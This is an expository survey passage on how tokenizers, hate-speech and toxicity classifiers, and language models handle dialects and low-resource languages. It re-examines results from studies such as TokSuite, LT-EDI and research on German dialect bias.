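
To test the tokenizer's effect on learning, researchers have to train otherwise identical models from scratch. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such models for *TokSuite*, each with about a billion parameters and a different existing tokenizer, on the same English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text. They then tested the models on simple questions, both in their original form and with changes such as typing errors, missing accents and unusual characters.

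Depending on the tokenizer, models lost an average of 17% to 27% of their original accuracy. Token counts, parity and vocabulary size did not explain which tokenizers did well. The most robust was TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues think it may have done well because it splits a word in much the same way wherever the word appears, whereas many tokenizers use different tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it.

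TokenMonster's model also scored lower on the unchanged questions, so its small relative loss does not make it the best model overall. The test includes dialect versions, including several varieties of Farsi, but the 17–27% averages exclude them. Those averages are evidence about misspelled and unusual text, which resembles dialect writing in some ways but lacks a dialect's regular grammar and vocabulary.

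#### A tokenizer designed for equal token counts

Unlike those 14 tokenizers, the one in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) is designed for parity. Ordinary byte-pair encoding starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The languages with the most text therefore determine most of the merges.

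The parity-aware version changes how the program chooses each merge:

1. Measure how many tokens each language currently needs for the same set of translated sentences.
2. Find the language that needs the most.
3. Merge the most frequent pair in that language's training text.
4. Apply the merge to every language, then start again.

If a passage currently takes 30 tokens in English, 36 in German and 55 in Tamil, the next merge comes from Tamil, even if some German pair is a thousand times as frequent.

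On 30 languages, this reduced the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.007. The coefficient is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. Overall compression hardly changed, so speakers of large languages lost very little.

Foroutan and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. They used hybrid tokenizers instead of the most equal one. The hybrids choose half of their merges in the ordinary way, and they reduced the coefficient from 0.067 to about 0.03. The table compares the simpler hybrid with ordinary byte-pair encoding in five of the languages.

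| Language | Ordinary | Parity-aware hybrid | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 32.9% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Arabic | 38.2% | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| Tamil | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Bengali | 25.0% | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Persian | 42.8% | 39.2% | 25.0% |

The hybrid did better in 14 languages, worse in 6 and equally well in 2. Almost all the differences were within the standard errors of about 2 to 5 points. Foroutan and colleagues reasonably conclude that fairer token counts did no systematic harm.

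The results are less informative about benefits, because several of the models were barely better than guessing, as in Tamil and Bengali, and the test could have missed a real improvement. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, became more even across languages, and the few languages with especially high values under ordinary byte-pair encoding no longer stood out. Equal token counts may therefore help the worst-served languages somewhat, but they did not produce a clear gain in accuracy.

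Foroutan and colleagues' lists of 30 and 60 languages include no dialects. Their method could be applied to Bavarian if someone supplied text labelled as Bavarian and a small set of translated sentences. In their tests, 100 sentences per language were enough to reduce the coefficient to 0.014. But, as with XLM-R's vocabulary, Bavarian text labelled as German would not benefit.

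## Hate speech detection and judgements of dialect speakers

A content filter that misclassifies a Tamil comment may delete a harmless post or leave a threat online. The character-level tests of tokenization used matched sentences, but developers of content filters must use whatever people have written, and their collections differ in subject, script and length as well as language. Scores on such data are closer to real use than most benchmark results, but harder to trace to a cause.

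### Detecting anti-LGBTQ+ comments with XLM-R

In the LT-EDI shared task, teams classified YouTube comments as homophobic, transphobic, or neither. The 2023 task covered English, Spanish, Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil. Wong, Durward and colleagues (2023) entered a system based on XLM-R, described in *cantnlp@LT-EDI-2023*. Because XLM-R had been trained on web pages, they first continued its pre-training on 50,000 tweets in each language, all sent from India in 2019. They then fine-tuned it on the labelled comments, repeating examples from the rarer classes.

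Many people type Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil in Latin letters, so Wong and colleagues also made a mixed-script version for these three languages. A program converted 12,500 of the 50,000 tweets in each language to Latin script.

The organizers ranked the teams by weighted F1, which counts each class by its size. "Neither" was the largest class in every language, so it helps to know what a program would score if it always gave that answer. If a share p of the comments belongs in "neither", the program has a precision of p and a recall of 1 for that class, and scores zero on the others:

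F1 for "neither" = 2p / (1 + p)

weighted F1 = p × 2p / (1 + p)

The table applies this to the class sizes in the training data. The test data may have had a slightly different mix.

| Language | Share "neither" | Always "neither" | XLM-R | After retraining | With mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| Hindi | 95% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Malayalam | 79% | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
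| Spanish | 53% | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 | – |
| Tamil | 78% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The score for Tamil improved most, from 0.70 to 0.93. The original score was barely better than always answering "neither", so XLM-R had learned almost nothing about detecting abuse in Tamil before the retraining. It may have needed more informal Tamil, or one training run may have failed, as some XLM-R runs did in DialectBench. Wong and colleagues give only one score for each model, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

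According to the paper's abstract, retraining improved the results in every language and task, but the Hindi score fell from 0.93 to 0.92 and rose to 0.97 only with mixed scripts. In a second task with seven finer classes, Malayalam stayed at 0.86 after retraining. English rose from 0.15 to 0.54 in that task, still below the score of about 0.59 that always choosing the largest class would have achieved.

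The mixed-script results are also puzzling. Wong and colleagues added Latin-script text largely because XLM-R's training data included no Malayalam in Latin letters. But on the three-class task, the Malayalam score fell by a point while the Hindi score rose, even though XLM-R had already been trained on romanized Hindi.

The tweets differed from XLM-R's original training text in place, date and style. The model's Spanish score rose by three points after retraining on Spanish tweets sent from India. Those tweets are very unlikely to have taught it much about how people write in Spain or Latin America, so their informal style may have helped. This evidence is weak because a problem with the labels made the Spanish entry invalid. Only a controlled test of continued pre-training could separate the effects of place, date and style.

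### When class balance decides the score

In 2024 the task grew to ten languages and switched to macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. The best English score fell from a weighted 0.97 in 2023 to a macro 0.496, and the best Hindi score fell from 0.98 to 0.458. Most of that drop probably comes from the new metric.

Wong and Durward (2024), in *cantnlp@LT-EDI-2024*, entered another version of XLM-R. In their English data, 94% of comments were in the "neither" class. A program that always gives that answer gets:

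- F1 for "neither" = (2 × 0.94) / (1 + 0.94) = 0.969
- macro F1 = (0.969 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.323
- weighted F1 = 0.94 × 0.969 = 0.911

Their official English score was 0.323. The next table shows the same comparison for all ten languages. Tulu, a language of southern India, had only two classes, so its F1 is divided by two.

| Language | Share "neither" | Always "neither", macro F1 | Wong and Durward | Best team |
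|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95% | 0.32 | 0.326 | 0.458 |
| English | 94% | 0.32 | 0.323 | 0.496 |
| Malayalam | 79% | 0.29 | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Tamil | 77% | 0.29 | 0.555 | 0.880 |
| Tulu | 74% | 0.43 | 0.452 | 0.707 |
| Marathi | 73% | 0.28 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Spanish | 57% | 0.24 | 0.496 | 0.582 |
| Gujarati | 47% | 0.21 | 0.962 | 0.968 |
| Kannada | 44% | 0.20 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Telugu | 39% | 0.19 | 0.965 | 0.971 |

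The Hindi classifier almost certainly answered "neither" nearly every time as well. Wong and Durward tried six versions on their own test split, varying the kind of retraining and whether the classifier covered one language or all ten, and every version scored 0.32 on Hindi. Unlike the year before, they did nothing to offset the shortage of abusive examples.

Differences in class balance produced the large gap between XLM-R's scores on English and its higher scores on Telugu and Gujarati. The model is unlikely to handle those two languages far better than English, because its pre-training corpus contained vastly more English. Of the 3,726 English comments, 221 were homophobic and nine were transphobic. Wong and Durward held back a tenth of the data for testing, which would contain about one transphobic comment, yet the F1 for that class makes up a third of the macro score.

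Under weighted F1, an English filter that never detected any abuse would score 0.91, so a reader might conclude that it worked about as well as the Malayalam system of 2023.

Class balance does not fully explain the differences in scores between languages. The best Spanish system scored only 0.582 on fairly balanced classes, while the best Malayalam system scored 0.942 on much less balanced data. Wong and Durward's Spanish classifier scored 0.87 on their own split but 0.496 on the official test, so the official comments probably differed from the training comments. A fair comparison between languages would need similar numbers of comments in each class, drawn and labelled in the same way, and nine transphobic comments are too few for that.

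#### Tulu before and after retraining

Tulu is the only one of the ten languages that was absent from XLM-R's training data. On Wong and Durward's own split, a Tulu classifier built on the original XLM-R scored 0.72. After either kind of retraining, the score fell to 0.43, the same as always predicting "neither".

The extra text probably didn't make the model worse at Tulu, because a classifier trained on all ten languages also scored 0.43 using the original XLM-R without retraining. More likely, the Tulu classifiers tended to predict the larger class because Tulu had the fewest labelled comments. Wong and Durward also suspect the small dataset, along with heavy use of Latin script. The first result does show that XLM-R can learn something useful about a language missing from its pre-training data, perhaps because it saw related languages such as Kannada, but the test split was small and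 the score comes from one run.

Wong and Durward conclude that mixed-script text improved results for most languages, but there is little evidence that the mix of scripts caused the improvement. In the version they submitted, the added text consisted of Wikipedia abstracts, half of them converted to Latin letters, and the labelled comments. Spanish needed no conversion, but its score on their own split still rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

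### Geographic bias in labelled data

Retraining changes which unlabelled text a model learns from, but a classifier also learns from people's decisions about what counts as abuse. The English comments in the LT-EDI task come from *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected comments on videos popular in India, then recruited three members of an LGBT society at a university in Galway, Ireland, to label the English ones.

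The annotators needed help with Indian usage. Some commenters used "sissy" politely to mean "sister", and others used the number 9 as an insult. Chakravarthi and colleagues explained both, but the annotators could only ask about expressions they noticed. The annotators also marked comments mixing Tamil and English as "non-English", so the English set lost text typical of how many Indians write online. Dialect made the Tamil comments difficult to annotate because commenters spelled words as they pronounced them, and annotators had to reread some comments several times.

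In *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, Wong (2024) tested how much the choice of labelled data matters. He trained one XLM-R classifier on the Indian YouTube comments and another on tweets that other researchers had found by searching for slurs. Both had the same extra pre-training on tweets from 12 countries.

| Training data | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | F1 for anti-LGBTQ+ class |
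|---|---|---|---|
| Indian YouTube comments | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Tweets found by slurs | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Despite these scores, the two classifiers behaved differently when Wong ran them on English tweets from the 12 countries, with 10,000 tweets per country for each month from mid-2018 to mid-2023. The one trained on YouTube comments flagged 50 times as many tweets as the other on average. It also flagged a larger share in Ghana, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and the Philippines than in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States. The other classifier flagged a larger share in the second group of countries.

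Since both classifiers processed the same tweets, real differences between the countries cannot explain both rankings, and at least one ranking must come from the training data. Nobody had labelled the tweets, so the true amount of abuse is unknown, but there are signs that both classifiers made errors. The YouTube version flagged between 5% and 10% of tweets in every country, close to the 5.8% of abusive comments in its training data. That rate is suspiciously high because the tweets covered all subjects, while the training comments came from videos about LGBTQ+ people. Words such as "god" and "bible" were prominent among the tweets it flagged, so it may have learned to treat religious language as a sign of hostility. The other classifier apparently confused the names Mike and Dylan with a slur that shares some of their letters.

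*Geographic Dialect Bias in Multiclass Classification Models*, an earlier abstract by Wong, describes similar errors in New Zealand. A classifier trained on American tweets often flagged harmless posts containing "trigger" or "bugger", which is a mild, everyday word in New Zealand. The errors persisted even though Wong had retrained the underlying language model on social media text. The 2024 paper reports that, because of words such as "bugger" and "digger", an existing hate speech classifier made rural New Zealand look more hateful than the country as a whole.

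Unlabelled local text can teach a model that "bugger" is common in New Zealand, but the classifier may still not learn that the word is inoffensive there if the labelled examples suggest otherwise. Someone who knows the variety has to label at least some of the data or check a sample of what the classifier flags.

### Toxicity detection across dialects

The best-known evidence of dialect bias in content filters concerns African American Language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two influential studies from 2019. One found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this variety. The other found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Later work traced part of the problem to the annotators, since those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs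 were more likely to rate the variety as toxic.

Some later measurements are less careful. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a popular toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American Language and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 for the African American Language tweets and 0.148 for the others. But the tweets were not matched for content, a program had assigned the dialect labels, and Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so the gap could include real differences in swearing or insults. The result agrees with the 2019 studies but is weak evidence on its own.

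Errors of this kind can also affect the training data of later language models. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), developers use similar filters to remove harmful text from training data, and these filters disproportionately remove writing by and about minorities. The word blocklist used to filter C4, a much simpler tool, had a comparable effect on African American Language.

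Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three fairly small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties on a five-point scale. They measured consistency within each language as

1 − average of |accuracy on the standard − accuracy on the dialect|

Average consistency was 96%, while the models agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time. The consistency measure compares only overall accuracy, so changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. With accuracy near 50%, a model could change many of its ratings in a dialect and still look consistent.

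Most of the dialect text in that test came from translation software or programs that apply dialect rules. Human translation is slower but avoids some of the resulting errors. *BIDWESH* (Manzoor, 2025) presents 9,183 items from a Bangla hate speech collection, translated into the Barishal, Noakhali and Chittagong dialects and checked by hand. Earlier Bangla datasets had covered only the standard variety. Translation may still miss insults that exist only in a dialect, which a standard-language filter is most likely to overlook.

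### Harmful content in Arabic dialects

Arabic now has larger tests with text originally written in dialect. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), teams of annotators wrote 24,051 safe and unsafe prompts in Standard Arabic and five dialects. The strongest classifier was MARBERTv2, an encoder pre-trained on dialectal tweets and fine-tuned on these prompts. The table gives its macro F1 for deciding whether a prompt is safe, and for sorting unsafe prompts into categories such as fraud and hate speech.

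| Variety | Examples in dataset | Safe or unsafe | Category of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan Arabic scored lowest because its vocabulary is more distinctive and it had less training data. The second reason doesn't fit the counts, since Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian all scored higher with fewer examples.

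The choice of safe prompts may be a better explanation. In the published counts, every safe Palestinian and Algerian prompt is in the "adult content" category, which has no unsafe prompts in those dialects. A classifier could therefore separate safe from unsafe by recognizing the topic. The safe Moroccan prompts are about self-harm, harming others and harassment, and many unsafe ones cover the same topics. There, the classifier has to make much harder distinctions, such as telling a request for help from a request for instructions.

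The safe and unsafe prompts in Standard Arabic and Syrian also cover the same topics, yet MARBERTv2 scored 0.96 on both. But these two sets had 1,843 and 1,535 safe examples, compared with 652 in Moroccan. Dialect may account for some of the 11-point gap between Moroccan and these two, but the comparison with Palestinian and Algerian provides little evidence about dialect.

The category scores have a similar weakness. The three dialects with the lowest scores, Palestinian, Algerian and Moroccan, are also the three without unsafe adult content, the category that human annotators agreed on most.

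#### Sexism in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, chose their annotators more carefully. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, all born and still living in the country concerned, judged whether each comment was sexist. The table shows macro F1 against the majority label for four of the models. AraBERT is a fine-tuned encoder, and the other three are language models that received a definition of sexism and eight examples.

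| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| AraBERT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fanar 9B | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Here all four models did worst on Egyptian, usually the best-resourced Arabic dialect, and best on Moroccan, on which MARBERTv2 had done worst in the safety test. Neither test therefore supports a general ranking of dialects by difficulty. Each test's ranking depends on its comments, annotators and task.

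The lower scores on the Egyptian comments are hard to explain. Annotators agreed unanimously on 70.5% of these comments, more than for either of the other dialects, so the labels were not unusually uncertain. Only 34.5% were sexist, compared with 49.2% of the Moroccan comments, and models that flag too many comments as sexist will make more mistakes when fewer of them are. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that this difference, the share of disputed comments, and the text's distance from Standard Arabic did not fully account for the lower scores.

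GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist. Between 71% and 86% of its errors were false alarms, whereas AraBERT's errors were more evenly split between false alarms and missed sexism. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the encoders classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or rules about modesty, and all three annotators had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. These errors may reflect a different standard from the annotators' rather than a failure to understand the comments.

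The annotators also disagreed with each other. Two of the three Moroccans labelled 53–54% of the test comments sexist, and the third labelled 35%. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two 83–85% of the time and with the third 73% of the time. If all three had judged like the third, the model's score on Moroccan would probably have been lower, even with the same ability to read the dialect. Three people cannot represent a country's views on sexism, so differences of a few points between dialects may only reflect who took part.

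Another limit of the sample is that Bazaid and Zubiaga used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find likely sexist comments and deliberately included more of those. They kept many other comments too, but sexist comments that Llama missed are probably under-represented. If Llama missed more of them in one dialect, that dialect will look easier to classify in the test than it is.

### How language models judge dialect speakers

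A model can understand a text and still treat its writer unfairly. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models for such bias, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They covered seven regional varieties in Germany: Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian and Saterland Frisian.

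They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each variety. GPT-4o translated the texts into Standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Each prompt then described two writers in one of two ways:

- **Dialect usage:** the model received a text in dialect from one writer and the Standard German version from the other.
- **Dialect naming:** the prompt stated only that one person writes in, say, Bavarian dialect and the other in Standard German. It included no sample of their writing.

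In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five fitted a common stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and five fitted the opposite. The score was

bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

If four of the five adjectives given to the dialect writer mean "uneducated", and four of the five given to the other writer mean "educated", the bias is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no consistent association, and 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype.

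In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of the two people and then made choices about them, such as which one to send to a careers stall for psychiatrists and which to a stall for farmworkers. Each stereotypical choice counted as +1 and each opposite choice as −1.

Bui and colleagues tested ten models for bias on six traits, using prompts that either named a dialect or contained text written in it, for 120 combinations per task. The bias differed significantly from zero in 113 combinations on the adjective task and 117 on the decision task. On education, GPT-5 Mini had an association score of 0.98 when the dialect was named and 1.0 when it was used. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 on decisions about education when the dialect was named, which means it made the stereotypical choice about 96% of the time.

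"Friendly" was the only positive stereotype in the test, and its results were mixed. In the decision task, the models treated dialect speakers as friendlier, as people in Germany tend to. In the association task, 9 of the 14 significant results linked dialect speakers with being less friendly.

#### Naming the dialect

Naming the dialect usually produced a stronger bias than showing text written in it. For decisions, the two conditions differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming scored higher in 88% of those. For adjectives, they differed in 44 of 60, and naming scored higher in 70% of those. Earlier studies of other groups, including speakers of African American English, had found less bias when the prompt named the group. Developers may have trained models to avoid open prejudice about race while paying little attention to dialect.

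The naming results are also the clearest evidence that the bias was against the writers themselves. Those tests included no dialect text, so poor tokenization or unfamiliar spelling cannot have caused it.

For the prompts that contained dialect, Bui and colleagues tested whether the models were simply reacting to what looked like mistakes. They altered about half the words in the Standard German texts by changing letters or by adding, removing or replacing words. For every trait except friendliness, the bias was stronger against real dialect than against this altered German, though the difference was not significant for every model. The comparison is imperfect because the altered text may not have differed from Standard German by the same amount as the dialects did.

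*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control to study Egyptian Arabic. Models usually assigned a higher probability to sentences with features of prestigious Cairo Arabic than to versions with features of Sa'idi, a less prestigious variety from southern Egypt. But when the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above one with meaningless forms about 90% of the time, so the models had evidently learned that Sa'idi forms were real Arabic.

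#### Larger models and real decisions

Bui and colleagues compared large and small models from the same family and found more bias in the larger ones, which suggests that the bias does not come from poor understanding. When the decision task used dialect text, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference. Larger models are probably better at recognizing a dialect, which would give them more opportunity to apply a stereotype. But the larger model was still more biased in 17 of 18 cases when the prompt named the dialect and no recognition was needed.

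In a statement from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), co-author Katharina von der Wense attributes the associations to social assumptions in the training data. This is plausible because the models mostly reproduced stereotypes already known from surveys, but the experiments did not trace any association to particular texts.

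The scores probably exaggerate how often dialect would change a real decision. The model had to divide adjectives or options between two writers who differed only in their language. A model with even a slight tendency to link dialect with farming could choose the farm stall for the dialect writer nearly every time. An employer's software would normally also have a CV and other information, and might assess one applicant at a time. The study shows that the stereotypes are present and consistent across models, but measuring their effect on hiring would require realistic applications.

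Training on more dialect text could help a filter that misclassifies harmless Bavarian phrases as insults, but it would not necessarily help with a model that interprets the phrases correctly and still rates their writers less favourably. Developers could test for this bias against writers by giving a toxicity classifier the same Standard German comment twice, once with a note that the writer normally uses Bavarian. Any consistent change in the score would have to come from the note, because the comment is identical.

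## Experiments in training models to handle dialects

More Bavarian text might improve a classifier that makes errors on Bavarian, but most dialects have little text to add. Some researchers therefore train models on distorted standard-variety text, without any dialect text. Others continue training a model on unlabelled dialect text, or use pairs of sentences with the same meaning in the dialect and the standard variety. All of these methods start from an existing model, whereas parity-aware tokenization requires training a new one.

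### Training on distorted standard text

Srivastava and Chiang continued pre-training Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web pages from mC4, after corrupting the text in several ways. A model trained on many misspellings of *heute* ("today") may depend less on exact spelling, and so handle the South Tyrolean form *heinte* better.

They compared six conditions. The examples use the German for "Is it raining today?", which in South Tyrolean is *Regnt s heinte*.

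| Condition | Change to the text | Example tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No further training | – |
| Clean text | None | Reg · net · es · heute |
| Character noise | Adds, drops, replaces or swaps letters, at most one change per word | Reg · net · es · hel · te |
| Tokenizer dropout | Keeps the letters but splits some words into smaller tokens | Reg · net · es · he · ute |
| Token replacement | Replaces some tokens with random ones | Reg · zu · es · heute |
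| Sound-based noise | Changes letters to imitate sound differences between related varieties | Reg · net · ec · hö · uta |

In the four noisy conditions, about half of the documents stayed unchanged, so the model still trained on normal text. For character noise, the program picked a separate rate for each remaining document, from none of its words to all of them. Srivastava and Chiang set the rates of tokenizer dropout and sound-based noise to break up words about as much as character noise did, so any difference between these three conditions should come from the kind of noise rather than the amount.

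Retraining all 7 billion parameters would be expensive, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If the matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. Matrix B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and matrix A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Each run covered about 82 million tokens and took about 30 hours on one graphics card.

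The nine tests covered German, Italian and Arabic. The German and Italian tests were on intent classification, finding names, and slot filling (marking the words that give details such as the time of an alarm). The Arabic tests were on topic classification, sentiment classification and finding names. The classifiers learned only from labelled text in the standard variety.

### How much of the gain comes from noise

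Five kinds of further training were each compared with the original model on nine tests, and the dialect score rose in 43 of the 45 comparisons. The average gain was 3.0 points on dialects and 0.79 on standard text. These figures do not isolate the effect of noise, because nine of the comparisons involved training on clean text. The table lists the conditions separately, and its second column gives the average gain over all nine tests, calculated from the published scores.

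| Training text | Average dialect gain (points) | German intent, dialects | Arabic topic, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 61.1 | 73.9 |
| Clean text | 2.8 | 65.4 | 76.8 |
| Tokenizer dropout | 2.2 | 63.3 | 76.1 |
| Token replacement | 2.8 | 64.1 | 76.5 |
| Sound-based noise | 2.7 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| Character noise | 4.3 | 71.2 | 77.6 |

Only character noise did clearly better than clean text on average. On German requests, clean text improved results by 4.3 points and character noise added another 5.8. On Arabic topics, clean text added 2.9 points and noise only 0.8, which is fewer than two sentences per dialect in a 204-sentence test. Leaving out the three Arabic files that overlap with the standard raises the advantage of noise to only 1.5 points.

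Averaged over each language's three tests, training with character noise raised scores by 3.8 points in German and 0.7 in Italian compared with training on clean text, but lowered them by 0.1 in Arabic. This makes sense because random letter changes imitate the spelling differences in the German dialects but teach a model nothing about the different vocabulary and grammar of the Arabic ones. Llama-2's tokenizer may also matter. It already splits Arabic into tokens averaging 1.1 characters, so a wrong letter hardly changes how it splits a word.

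The effects of noise and extra training are easiest to tell apart in Swiss German. Training on clean German text slightly lowered intent accuracy, from 53.0% to 51.9%, while training with character noise raised it to 60.0%. In Bavarian, clean text raised accuracy from 62.8% to 71.7%, and noise raised it further, to 77.8%.

The original model classified the South Tyrolean request *stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah* ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as booking a restaurant. After training on character noise, it recognized the alarm. Corrections like this outnumbered new errors on most tests. The exception was slot filling, where the model mislabeled more tokens that it had previously gotten right than it corrected. Slot-filling scores still rose because Srivastava and Chiang used macro F1, which gives rare slot types as much weight as common ones.

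Training with noise did not close the gap between Standard German, where the model was 95.5% accurate on requests, and the dialects, where it was 71.2% accurate. The slot filling score in Standard German also fell, from 30.8 to between 28.2 and 28.7 in all five conditions. One of those conditions used clean text, so noise cannot have been the main cause of the fall.

### Do the kinds of noise work differently?

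To find out how the gains came about, Srivastava and Chiang measured how well each model predicted dialect text:

bits per character = −log₂ p(text) / number of characters

Lower values are better, and dividing by the number of characters keeps them comparable when words split into different numbers of tokens. The researchers also calculated the cosine similarity between the model's representations of a standard sentence and its dialect version.

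With clean text, tokenizer dropout and token replacement, accuracy tended to improve more where the model got better at predicting the language, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.41. With character noise, the accuracy gains correlated with how similarly the model represented standard and dialect sentences (0.81), but not with prediction (0.01). Sound-based noise gave much the same pattern (0.70 and 0.08). Srivastava and Chiang conclude that changing letters teaches a model to represent standard and dialect sentences alike, while the other methods mainly make it better at predicting the language.

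This is plausible, but the correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence than it appears. Its p-value implies that it is based on about 11 varieties of three languages. Similarity started at 0.78 for German and 0.99 for Arabic, so it had much more room to rise for German, which also gained the most from character noise. A general difference between German and Arabic could therefore produce the correlation even if similarity had no effect on accuracy.

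Some of the averages also fit the explanation badly. Token replacement raised German similarity more than clean text did (to 0.871 against 0.852) but improved intent accuracy less. Tokenizer dropout made German dialect text slightly harder to predict (3.7 bits per character against 3.6), yet accuracy still went up. The methods seem to change the model in different ways, but it is much less certain which of those changes improve classification.

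### The test on a second model

Srivastava and Chiang repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2-7B, which had been trained on much more multilingual text. They ran each condition once and left out Italian. The table gives the dialect scores.

| Test | Original model | Clean text | Character noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German intent | 61.9 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| German slot filling | 25.6 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
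| German names | 63.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Arabic topic | 82.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Arabic sentiment | 62.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Arabic names | 66.4 | 53.6 | 66.2 |

Training on text with character noise gave better results than training on clean text in all six tests. The benefit of further training over the original model carried over less well, appearing in four tests with noise and only two with clean text. The drop of almost 13 points on Arabic names may be due to one bad run, since the score on Standard Arabic also fell sharply.

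A likely reason for the difference is that Llama-2 still had a lot to learn from ordinary German and Arabic text, while Qwen2 had already learned much of it. If so, more standard text alone would probably help newer multilingual models little. The gain of about 8 points from noise on German requests is more encouraging, because it appeared in a model that was trained differently from Llama-2 but started from almost the same score.

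### Further training on dialect text

Developers who have some dialect text can train a model on it. Wong and colleagues retrained XLM-R on tweets sent from India, but in later experiments researchers selected text by language variety.

*Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) adapted three models to Québec French with a very small dataset, using LoRA to update about 1% of the parameters. Scores on the Québec tests improved, with minimal losses on standard French. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) extended the approach to nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It paired its Québec tests with equivalents in standard French to distinguish gains in the dialect from general improvement in French.

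In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) studied English dialects at every stage of building an assistant. They started with three models and trained each on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which contains speech and writing from many countries. They used 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Hong Kong English.

They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, and finally aligned them by training them to prefer some answers over others. One version of the experiment used example answers in standard English for fine-tuning. In the other, a program called Multi-VALUE first rewrote those answers with grammatical features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

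The table shows the version with standard example answers. GLUE is a collection of English classification and comparison tasks, and VALUE has such tasks in African American English. The last column shows the range across three alignment methods.

| Model and test | Original | After dialect text | After fine-tuning | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6–64.3 |
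| Qwen3 8B, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8–66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.9–49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 42.8–44.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0–52.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 43.4–45.5 |

Training on dialect text lowered every score in the table, including those on VALUE. Fine-tuning then recovered the loss on VALUE for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored higher on the dialect test than on the standard one, which skill with dialect is unlikely to explain on its own. Results were also mixed on a separate test of sentiment in Australian, British and Indian English. Qwen rose from 86.1 for the original model to 90.2 after fine-tuning, while Llama and Gemma each lost two to three points.

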